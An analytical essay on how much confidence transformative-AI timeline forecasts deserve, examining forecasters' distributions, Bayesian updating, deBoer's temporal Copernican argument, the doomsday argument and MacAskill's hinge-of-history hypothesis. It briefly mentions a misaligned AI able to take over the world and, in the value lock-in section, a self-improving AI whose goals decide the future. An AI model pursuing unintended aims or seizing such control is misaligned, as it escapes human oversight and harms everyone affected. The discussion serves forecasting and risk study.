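# Confidence in forecasts of transformative AI, and whether the present is a special time to judge from

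## What a timeline forecast says and why its confidence needs defending

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Academics, forecasting platforms, policy institutes and the heads of AI companies make them, and governments, funders and people choosing careers plan around them. The estimates differ widely. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, forecast that 2027 would probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team working without AI. Three months earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord had told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, although he could not rule out its arriving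 within nine months. Readers need to know which event each date refers to in order to interpret it.

### Which event

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, traces the definition of transformative AI to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 used the term for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters then have to choose an observable threshold, and their choices differ. Some use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord uses a lower threshold in his essay *Broad Timelines*, which the research group Forethought published in March 2026. He would count AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing aims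 that its makers did not intend). A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay objected that these events might come years apart and need separate forecasts. The objection is fair, though a few years matter little to a forecast like Ord's, whose plausible range runs from 3 years to 100.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work, though the bar varies here too. OpenAI's charter uses most economically valuable work as its standard. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, requires AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a much harder test. The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues,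 AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Part of that gap may come from the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Alexander forecasts the delay separately, giving even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them.

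The words are still usable despite this. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't tell exactly when they enter it, but while still in the valley they can sensibly plan to rope themselves together before they reach it.

### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers later years and the possibility that AGI never comes. Someone who names a single date has picked one point from a distribution like this. The choice of point matters a good deal, since Alexander's 25% and 75% dates are 18 years apart.

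Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it in March 2026, is a probability curve for when AI will equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would come by then. The curve climbs steeply from the present and then tails off over decades, so most of the probability lies after the peak. The median, the point at which arrival becomes as likely as not, fell in 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later.

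Ord complains that almost anyone who hears "four years" will understand "between three and five". A policymaker who grasped the whole curve would instead understand that transformative AI could arrive anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even that range. He thinks "no idea when it will happen" is a fairly good summary, though he grants that it understates how much information the curve contains.

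It undersells it by quite a lot. Kokotajlo had even odds on his milestone by 2030. Ord, whose own curve has a similar shape, puts about 20% on transformative AI within five years. The milestones differ somewhat, but two people with broad distributions can evidently disagree by more than a factor of two about the near future. (Ord thinks everyone's distribution should be broad, mainly because informed people disagree so much.)

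Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved. In November 2026 he and his colleagues gave the same milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These newer numbers assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. If governments slow AI down and the milestone doesn't arrive by 2028, that alone would not show the forecast to be wrong.

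### Two meanings of "confident"

One way a forecaster can be confident is to have a narrow range of likely dates. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Kokotajlo gives even odds by 2030, which is a very different belief, although people describe both as having short timelines.

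The August 2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project show why some forecasts are narrower than others. They concern a nearer milestone, the "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would keep for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of reaching it by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Their 10% dates are five months apart and their 90% dates forty years apart, although they use the same model. They differ mostly in how much probability each leaves for a long delay, including delays that come from having misunderstood the problem. Alexander allows for dates past 2045 partly because of a "residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything".

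Confidence can also mean that new arguments or evidence would change a distribution little, which is separate from how narrow the distribution is. Radium-226 has a half-life of about 1,600 years, so the 80% interval for when a single atom will decay runs from roughly 240 to 5,300 years. That interval is very wide, but nothing a physicist could learn about the atom would change it. A commuter who expects the 8:14 train at 8:14 has a very narrow distribution, but one announcement could change it substantially.

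Lifland and colleagues meant something like stability when they wrote in August that their dates had hardly changed but that they felt "somewhat more confident". They had estimated the arrival of the automated coder in three ways, using the length of coding tasks that AI can finish, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three answers nearly agreed. Less than three months later METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The forecast was therefore less stable than the agreement among the three methods had suggested. The same people had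 chosen the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge in a footnote to the August update that they might have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they already held.

More evidence also does not always narrow a distribution. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty, AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that the uncertainty could easily increase. If progress looked slower, the probability would spread over many more late years.

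### How far evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence ought to change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H | E) / P(not H | E)  =  (P(H) / P(not H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not H))
```

H is the claim and E is the evidence. The prior is the claim's probability before counting that evidence, and the prior odds express that probability as a ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

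Suppose 1 in 20 used cars at an auction has flood damage, so the prior odds of damage are 1 to 19. One car smells musty. If 60% of flooded cars smell musty and 6% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the odds of damage rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. The smell is strong evidence of flooding, but the car is still probably undamaged because so few of the cars were flooded.

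The 1 in 20 came from a choice of reference class, the set of cases treated as comparable in order to get a base rate. The buyer used all the cars at the auction. If this car came from a coastal town where 1 car in 4 was flooded last autumn, the prior odds are 1 to 3, and the same smell raises the probability of damage to 77%. Both base rates are accurate, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to start from. The choice is harder for someone forecasting AI, because transformative AI might belong with ambitious research goals in general, with technologies that enthusiasts announced too early, or with the handful of past jumps in economic growth, and these classes give very different starting points.

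Forecasters call reasoning from a reference class the outside view. The inside view works from the particulars of the case, such as how much computing power AI developers can buy and how fast their algorithms improve. When Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the main published models in 2023, the two its staff trusted most were an inside-view model and an outside-view model. Ajeya Cotra's inside-view model compared the computing power needed for AI with estimates drawn from biology, and gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Tom Davidson's outside-view model used little more than how long people had tried to build it and how much effort they had spent, and gave 11%. These figures are now old, but forecasters still disagree about method. Epoch AI's own staff split between weighting the two views equally and favouring the inside view.

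Multiplying likelihood ratios can also count the same evidence twice. Say the car buyer also finds rust under the seats, with a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying again gives odds of 80 to 19, or 81%. That is correct only if the rust is equally strong evidence once the buyer knows about the smell, and it may not be if a leaking sunroof could have caused both.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, made a related complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) about how people reacted to METR's findings. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so people should not have been surprised by what a report from inside Anthropic contained. A forecaster who had already given those statements full weight should have updated only modestly on the report. After reading the same report, Mowshowitz thought a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat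 less likely than not, while the AI Futures Project thought it was likely.

### The missing track record

In most fields, forecasters earn confidence by being well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. Checking calibration requires many resolved forecasts of the same kind. Sarma and colleagues point out that there are none for AGI, since it is a one-time event that has not happened.

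Even knowing the outcome would give only limited evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose Kokotajlo's even odds by 2030 and Ord's 20% within five years are forecasts of the same event over the same period. If the event happens in that period, the likelihood ratio favours Kokotajlo by 50 to 20, or 2.5. If it does not, the ratio favours Ord by 80 to 50, or 1.6. An observer who initially trusted the two equally would end up with 71% on Kokotajlo's forecast if the event happened and 38% if it did not, which is a real shift but not proof of skill.

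Forecasters do have records on shorter questions, such as whether a model will reach a given test score by a given date. These records are some evidence, because a person who misses badly on next year's test scores has probably misjudged the trend that a longer forecast extends. But Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on such questions and badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence. The short questions don't test the step from a test score to a transformed world. It is also unclear whose record to look at. AI researchers know the subject but have little training in forecasting. Superforecasters, who are selected for excellent records in forecasting tournaments, have that training but know less about AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other.

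### Three claims of privilege

Without a track record, a confident forecaster has to rely on argument, and a good part of the argument is usually a claim about the position from which the forecaster is judging. Three such claims are in circulation:

- The present is unusually important: what people do now will shape the future more than what people do at most other times.
- The present is an unusually good position from which to foresee AI: forecasters today have working systems and measurements that forecasters in 1970 or 2010 lacked.
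- Some people now are better placed than others, above all those who work inside AI companies.

People often run these three claims together, so that evidence for one seems to support all of them. A ship at sea shows how each can be true without the other two. If the ship is among reefs in thick fog, the hour is as important as any in the voyage, but the lookout at the masthead can see no more of what is coming than the passengers on deck. If it is in open ocean on a clear day, everyone aboard can see the coast, but the hour matters very little because there is no decision to make until tomorrow. If it is in safe water under the usual haze, with the masthead just above it, the lookout sees further than the passengers, although the hour is neither important nor better for seeing than yesterday.

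The importance of the present does not justify a narrow distribution, as the example of the ship in the fog shows. It is also often a consequence of the forecast rather than support for it, since anyone who expects AI to transform the world by 2028 must think that these years are momentous. A general reason to doubt that one lives at a special time is therefore also a reason to doubt the forecast. If today's forecasters have better foresight, however, anyone willing to study the evidence could justifiably be more confident.

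Better access directly helps only the people who have it, and everyone else has to judge their testimony. For METR's estimate, four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. The four researchers may well know something that others do not. But an outsider who wants to adopt their confidence still has to estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable their conclusion would be if progress really had doubled than if it had not. The redactions cover much of the evidence that would help with that estimate.

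## The argument that no one should expect to live at a special time

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer gives a general reason to doubt that people now live at a special time, and so to doubt that transformative AI is near. Copernicus argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and cosmologists later assumed that humans do not observe the universe from any privileged place. DeBoer wants commentators, especially those who write about AI, to assume likewise that they do not live at a particularly important time in human history. He wrote the essay in 2024 to criticise the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and then named about a dozen others he thought made the same mistake, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Scott Alexander.

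His calculation has four steps:

1. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years and will last at least another 50,000, which makes 300,000 years in all.
2. Harari, if he is lucky, will live for 100 of them.
3. The most important period in human history is as likely to fall in one stretch of those years as in any other stretch of the same length.
4. The chance that it falls within Harari's life is therefore 100 in 300,000.

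DeBoer doesn't state step 3, but his conclusion doesn't follow without it. He also gives the result as ".33%", ten times the correct figure of 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000. On his own premises, his case is therefore stronger than he presented it.

It is also weaker in one respect, because important periods last for some time. If the most important one lasts 900 years, a 100-year life that begins anywhere in a 1,000-year window overlaps it, which brings the chance back up to 0.33%. DeBoer also asks about "a particularly important period", not only the most important one. With ten such periods, the chance of overlapping one is about 3%.

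He also argues from psychology that people overrate their own era because they experience everything from inside their own lives, and that some want their times to be important because they want to be important themselves. If he is right, a commentator's feeling that the present is momentous is poor evidence, since people would have that feeling in almost any century. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it should barely change the probability that the present is special, up or down. The bias is a reason to discount Harari's enthusiasm, but the claim that a special time is improbable depends entirely on the calculation.

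### Years, births and doublings

Alexander (2024) disputes step 3 in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, first checking it against two events. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and he thinks the biggest climate shock of the past 300,000 years is happening now. Both fall within deBoer's lifetime, which would be a remarkable coincidence if such events were equally likely in every century.

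The checks are shaky. After Clark (2024) forwarded the post to a mailing list, Russell Standish replied that the eruption of Mount Toba some 70,000 years ago had nearly wiped humans out, and that ice sheets had several times buried large parts of the planet. Alexander thinks Toba is overrated, but in a footnote he limits his claim about climate to "the past few millennia". His underlying point doesn't depend on either example, because nobody could have built a nuclear weapon in 184,500 BC.

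He then distinguishes three ways of spreading events over history, loosely following an argument of Toby Ord's. Asteroids strike at a steady rate per year. The greatest playwright in history is more likely to live when more people do, so there one should count births. New technologies tend to arrive when technology and the economy are advancing, so there one should count progress. The choice makes an enormous difference to how much of history falls within one present-day lifetime:

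| What one counts | Share within one present-day lifetime |
| --- | --- |
| Calendar years | 0.03% |
| People born | 7% |
| World output, in dollars added | 66% |
| World output, in proportional growth | 20% |
| Productivity, in absolute gains | 35% |
| Productivity, in proportional growth | 15% |

The figure for births agrees with PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, in which demographers at the Population Reference Bureau estimate that 117 billion people have ever been born and that 6.8% of them were alive in 2022. By their count only 9 billion births had taken place by 8000 BC. The first 95% of human history therefore holds about 8% of humanity, while the years since 1900 hold almost 11%. The estimate is rough, since no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the time it covers. But even if the true total were twice as large, the share alive today would still be about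 a hundred times deBoer's 0.033%. (DeBoer mentions the 7% himself, but only to say that people usually imagine something much higher.)

To measure progress, Alexander starts with world output, which has risen from about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born to about $120 trillion. In dollars, two-thirds of all growth has happened in deBoer's lifetime. Alexander thinks this overstates recent achievements. If farming raised a yield from 10 bushels to 100 and a new tractor raises it from 10,000 to 10,100, the tractor adds more bushels, but nobody would call it the bigger advance. So he uses the logarithm of output, which gives every doubling the same weight, and puts the share at 20%. Using total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, he gets about 15%, though he estimated that figure by eye from a paper.

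He settles on 15% as the prior probability that the most important single technological advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. To estimate the probability of a singularity, he uses the economist Robin Hanson's definition, an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubles the 15% to get about 30%. As a check, he points out that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago.

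### Testing the two calculations

Counting by a particular unit makes sense only if there is reason to think the events occur at a steady rate per unit. Asteroid impacts can be counted by calendar year because nothing people do affects when asteroids arrive. Counting inventions that way would mean that five million people with stone tools make important discoveries as often as eight billion people with laboratories. DeBoer doesn't believe this. He argues that the most consequential advances in history, including electrification, sanitation, germ theory and flight, date from roughly 1830 to 1970, which is about 0.05% of his 300,000 years.

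The analogy with Copernicus has a similar weakness. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, explain that astronomers can say what a typical place is because the universe looks much the same everywhere when averaged over large enough volumes. There is no such average over time, because the universe evolves. For example, the share of a galaxy's ordinary matter that is still gas starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as stars form, so its average depends on how much of the future is included. They conclude that nobody can define typicality in time without first restricting the context, for instance to the lifetime of the Sun. DeBoer restricts it to human history, but human life has changed far too much over that period for one century to represent another. Ćirković and Balbi add that one can reject temporal Copernicanism without believing that one's own time is paramount.

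Counting by progress is the most sensible of the three for AI, since people build new technology with the technology they already have. The results still range from 15% to 66%, and Alexander's preferred figures also depend on when the count begins. *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C.*, by the economist Brad DeLong (1998), provides a series that can be used to test different starting dates. DeLong mostly inferred income before 1820 from population growth, so the resulting percentages are only rough. Without his adjustment for new kinds of goods, and with Alexander's figure of a tripling since the early 1980s, deBoer's lifetime contains 19% of all doublings since 1500, 16% of those since the year 1, and 10% of those since 10,000 BC.

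Alexander's 20% fits a count that starts around 1500. But he doubles his share because there have been two revolutions, and one of them, agriculture, came thousands of years before 1500. A count that includes both has to start before farming, which gives a share of 10%. Doubling that gives 20%, while Alexander has 30%.

A more serious problem is that most of the growth he counts has already happened without bringing a third revolution. A share of past progress gives a chance for the future only if each future doubling is as likely to bring a revolution as each past one was. World output has doubled about fifteen times since 10,000 BC, and there have been two revolutions, or one for every seven or eight doublings. If output keeps tripling every four decades or so, the chance of another revolution is a little under 20% over the next four decades and about 5% over the next ten years. Because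 this rate is estimated from only two cases, it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Still, for someone forecasting the next decade, 5% is a better starting point than the 30% figure for a lifetime, and it is more than a thousand times what deBoer's method gives for the same ten years.

Growth has slowed since 1970. In DeLong's series, world output grew by 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1970 and by 3.2% a year from 1980 to 1995, and growth per person fell by about half. But the postwar boom is an odd baseline for normal growth. World output took fifteen centuries to triple after the year 1, then three centuries to triple again by 1800, and it has now tripled in about four decades. (Holden Karnofsky uses growth of this kind in a separate argument that the present is strange.) If growth halved again, the 5% for the next decade would fall to about 2.5%. The slowdown deBoer cites therefore changes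 the result by a factor of two at most, which is too little to correct a figure that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

DeBoer and Alexander are also partly answering different questions. DeBoer asks about the most important period in all of human history, including the future, whereas Alexander's 15% covers only history so far. If humanity has a long future, the most important period may well lie in it. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued on similar grounds that people now are probably not the most influential who will ever live. But a forecast of transformative AI doesn't depend on this being the most important period, just as the Industrial Revolution transformed the world whether or not something bigger comes later.

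### Reasoning from one's place among all people

Alexander also estimates how surprising it would be to find oneself in the last generation of humanity. If an apocalypse came tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would be alive for it, so nobody should think it absurd to be one of them. He concedes that this is not the chance that the present generation is the last, because humanity might go on for millions of years and trillions of births. He suspects that the doomsday argument could be used to get from one figure to the other but isn't sure how.

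The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the doomsday argument, the philosophers' version of reasoning from one's place in history. Nick Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* introduces it with urns. Suppose one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000, and nobody can tell which is which. Someone draws ball number 7 from one of them. That draw is 100,000 times more probable from the small urn, so the ball almost certainly came from there.

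Now replace the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, takes someone whose birth rank is about 60 billion (a lower estimate than the 117 billion above) and compares two hypotheses. Either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. An optimist who has considered asteroids, nuclear war and the rest gives the small total a probability of 5%. The calculation then runs:

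```
prior odds, small total to large total      5 : 95
likelihood ratio from a rank of 60 billion  (1 / 200 billion) / (1 / 200 trillion) = 1,000
posterior odds                              5,000 : 95, or about 98% for the small total
```

The likelihoods rest on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers in their reference class. If 200 billion people ever live, the chance of being any particular one of them is 1 in 200 billion.

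DeBoer and the defenders of the doomsday argument both presume that they are typical, but he uses the presumption to dismiss an apocalypse and they use it to predict one. Counted by births, his hoped-for 50,000 more years are very bad for typicality. At about 140 million births a year they would add 7 trillion people, which would put everyone alive today among the first 2% of humanity. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Our Infinite Predecessors* (2022) gives the implied limit. If the 60 billion people born so far are probably at least 5% of the total, then probably no more than 1.2 trillion will ever live, and at the current birth rate humanity would reach that number in about eight thousand years. The same reasoning counts against any future in which trillions of people settle the galaxy, however they manage it. (J. Richard Gott reached a related result from elapsed time alone.)

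Bostrom uses Adam and Eve to illustrate the strange consequences of the self-sampling assumption. If Eve conceives, billions of people will follow; otherwise, she and Adam will be the only people who ever live. A serpent argues that Eve would be extremely unlikely to find herself among the first two of billions of people, so her risk of pregnancy must be less than one in a billion. Given the assumption, the serpent's reasoning is sound. Bostrom takes this as a reason to consider a narrower reference class that leaves out some observers.

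Many critics reject the conclusion at an earlier point. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, argues that before considering birth rank, one should take account of the fact that one exists at all. A world with more people in it offers more chances to exist. This is the self-indication assumption, and it multiplies the prior odds of each hypothesis by the number of people it contains. With Bostrom's numbers:

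```
prior odds                         5 : 95
after counting one's existence     5 × 200 billion : 95 × 200 trillion = 1 : 19,000
after counting one's birth rank    1,000 : 19,000 = 1 : 19, or 5% for the small total
```

The two corrections cancel exactly, whatever totals one compares, and the optimist is back at 5%.

Whether to accept the extra step depends on whether one's existence was guaranteed. Olum imagines a large pool of volunteers in waiting rooms. An experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten of them into numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If the volunteers are picked at random, one who is picked should think tails a hundred times more likely than heads. If she then finds herself in one of the first ten rooms, she should return to even odds. If the experimenter had guaranteed her a place in advance, she would learn nothing about the coin from being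 picked, and finding herself in one of the first ten rooms should make her 99% confident of heads. The doomsday argument works only if one's existence was guaranteed like this. Olum sees no reason to think it was, because anyone is supposed to be able to use the argument, and the experimenter could not have guaranteed everyone a place.

This seems right about the volunteers, but it is less clear that merely possible people resemble a pool of volunteers. The assumption also has the awkward consequence that, before making any observation, someone who accepts it must favour a theory with a trillion times more observers than its rival by a factor of a trillion. *Is Many Likelier than Few? A Critical Assessment of the Self-Indication Assumption* reviews the arguments for the assumption and finds them all flawed or inconclusive.

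There are other ways to reach Olum's answer. The statistician Radford Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recommends conditioning on everything one knows, and finds that a birth rank of 60 billion then leaves the prior for the total number of humans who will ever live unchanged. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats a person's birth rank as part of the description of who she is. Her existence then rules out any total smaller than her rank but doesn't favour any of the remaining totals over another.

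Simpson (2016) argues in *Apocalypse Now?* that the shift doesn't disappear. He allows for observers being spread over many places, and finds that a preference for a larger total number of them then doesn't affect how many one should expect locally. His version of the argument gives a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year, or roughly 18% over a century, with or without the self-indication assumption.

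Neither side of this dispute helps deBoer's case. If the doomsday argument works, an early end to humanity is more probable than ordinary evidence suggests, and if the critics are right, ordinary evidence still sets the probability.

### How much evidence a low prior requires

DeBoer grants that people could live at a special time, but calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. By Bayes' rule, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 to raise his probability of 1 in 3,000 to even odds. People meet evidence that strong every day, such as a stranger's name on a passport. Three independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 15 each would also be enough, although evidence about AI is seldom independent. If the starting probability for the next decade were 5%, a combined ratio of 19 would give even odds.

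Alexander's own example is a newborn in Los Angeles. The prior probability of being born there is 0.05%, lower than almost anything a forecaster of AI has to overcome. A baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should nevertheless drop that number at once. A reader who replied under deBoer's essay compared him to an airline passenger who cites the rate of one crash in ten million departures after a wing has come off. (The reader's wing was nuclear weapons.)

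Neither example shows whether AI today is anything like a missing wing. Alexander evidently thinks the evidence is considerable. In Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2045, less than two years after giving a 30% chance of a singularity within a lifetime. AGI by his definition need not cause a new industrial revolution, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. If he thought AGI would cause one, he must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 7 to move from 30% to 75%.

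DeBoer has since turned to evidence as well. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's offer to bet Alexander that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by unemployment, output, wages and inequality. Both men can check these measures, which is a clear improvement on arguing about 300,000 years. But Alexander's own timeline also makes a fairly normal economy likely in early 2029, so a win for deBoer would be only weak evidence against Alexander's forecast. If deBoer lost, that would be strong evidence against his view.

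## Whether this is the most influential time in history

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill examines a more exact version of deBoer's question. He starts from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's 2011 claim that "we live during the hinge of history" and that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. Parfit gave almost no argument for this. MacAskill works out what the claim could mean and concludes that it is probably false. If he is right, forecasts that AI will soon settle humanity's whole future are probably wrong too.

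### What the hypothesis claims

MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. His hinge of history hypothesis is that people today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests that "among the most influential" could mean among the top million. His earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), is about whether this is the most influential century.

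He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should give their money away now or save it for their successors. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If civilisation could last for billions of years, waiting two centuries loses almost none of the future that the money might improve. These points favour saving, and the best counterargument would be that today's opportunities are far better than later ones.

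Influence in this sense depends on what someone could knowingly change, so it differs from importance. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would do, and could have talked him out of politics but didn't bother, counts as highly influential. A hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to determine the whole human future doesn't count, because they could not have known it. A century can therefore be decisive without being influential, if nobody living in it knows enough to affect the outcome deliberately.

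MacAskill knows of two views on which the hypothesis would be true or nearly true. One is the time of perils, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, people have recently gained the power to destroy themselves, first with nuclear weapons and soon with engineered pathogens, but do not yet have the wisdom or the settlements on other planets that would make them safe. The view supports the hypothesis only if people now are unusually able to reduce the risk of extinction and that risk later declines. If it stayed at 10% a century, humanity would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting another hundred centuries, and there would be no vast future to protect.

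The other view, value lock-in, is that some technology will soon let whoever is alive at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates it mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect the technology to be AI. In their account, an AI that can improve its own intelligence gets better at doing so with each improvement, and within days or weeks it may be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. What happens to every reachable star then depends on its goals, or on the goals of the people who control it, if any do. This version of value lock-in requires such an AI, whereas the time of perils could be real even if nobody ever built one.

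### The argument from a low prior

MacAskill takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, which the doomsday argument also uses. Under this assumption, a person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there, before we consider any evidence of how funny they are. If humans settle one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars as densely as the Earth, there will be about a trillion trillion people, and the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, it is 1 in 100 million.

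Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill says a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. The cases for the time of perils and for value lock-in are informal arguments about events that haven't happened. He can't see why they should count for much more than such a trial, let alone three million times as much.

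A low prior isn't much of an obstacle by itself, as the stranger's name on a passport showed. MacAskill's answer is that the hypothesis is also "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is fantastically improbable, yet a person who sees that order on the table should believe it. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, the person should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, someone who concludes that they live at the hinge of history should suspect their own reasoning first, because poor reasoning would lead many people in many centuries to the same conclusion. In the third century BC, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (Qin did unify China, so Li Si was at least right that the moment was a good one.)

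MacAskill's 2019 post illustrates this with numbers. Suppose that people living at the most influential time would certainly see strong signs of it, and that people in one ordinary century out of a hundred would see equally strong signs. MacAskill thinks one in a hundred is a low estimate, given the Reformation, the birth of several religions and two world wars. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. This is a better argument than deBoer's because it explains why the evidence has to be weak. MacAskill's figure is a guess, but historians could study how often such false alarms occur.

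### Whether the prior assumes survival

Andreas Mogensen objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that MacAskill's hypothesis is not the one Parfit had in mind. Mogensen points out that MacAskill's version includes the claim that astronomically many people will live. So anyone who knew the hypothesis to be true would know that humanity was going to survive and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, whereas Parfit thought this was the time to worry about it most.

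The obvious repair is to say only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. But the low prior doesn't survive the repair. Suppose a coin decides whether a raffle has 10 tickets or 1,990. The expected number of tickets is 1,000, yet the holder of one ticket has about a 5% chance of winning, because there may be only 10. What counts is the average of 1/N, where N is the number of tickets, and not 1 divided by the average of N. Mogensen applies this to people:

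```
N = people alive now or still to come, in millions
prior of being among the million most influential = E(1/N), not 1/E(N)

10% chance that the 7.7 billion now alive are the last:
E(1/N) ≥ 0.10 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000
```

That is 13 orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

MacAskill had already tried to address this in a correction to the 2019 post, where he explained that he was assessing the joint claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. He thinks this is a fair claim to assess because people who hold either view expect it to come true if people act wisely. His correction weakens Mogensen's calculation, because all of the extra probability in it comes from futures in which no one lives after us, and being among the most influential of the last 7.7 billion people is not what Parfit meant either.

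But the joint claim has its own problem, which Toby Ord raised in the comments under the post. He wrote that MacAskill's prior "proves too much", because it implies almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, even after looking at the evidence. How dangerous an engineered virus is depends on the virus, so it would be very odd if one could work it out from the number of stars that people might later settle.

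### Whether the prior should favour early times

Ord objected mainly to spreading the prior evenly. Extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, so an early one prevents all later ones. If each century has the same unknown chance of such an event, provided none has happened yet, the probability that it first happens in the *n*th century falls roughly as 1/*n*². Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if no such event has occurred, Ord gets a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for this century, or 1 in 4,000 on a slightly different assumption. Counting lives instead of years, which he prefers for reasons like those Alexander gave against deBoer, raises the chance to 5% or 2.5%.

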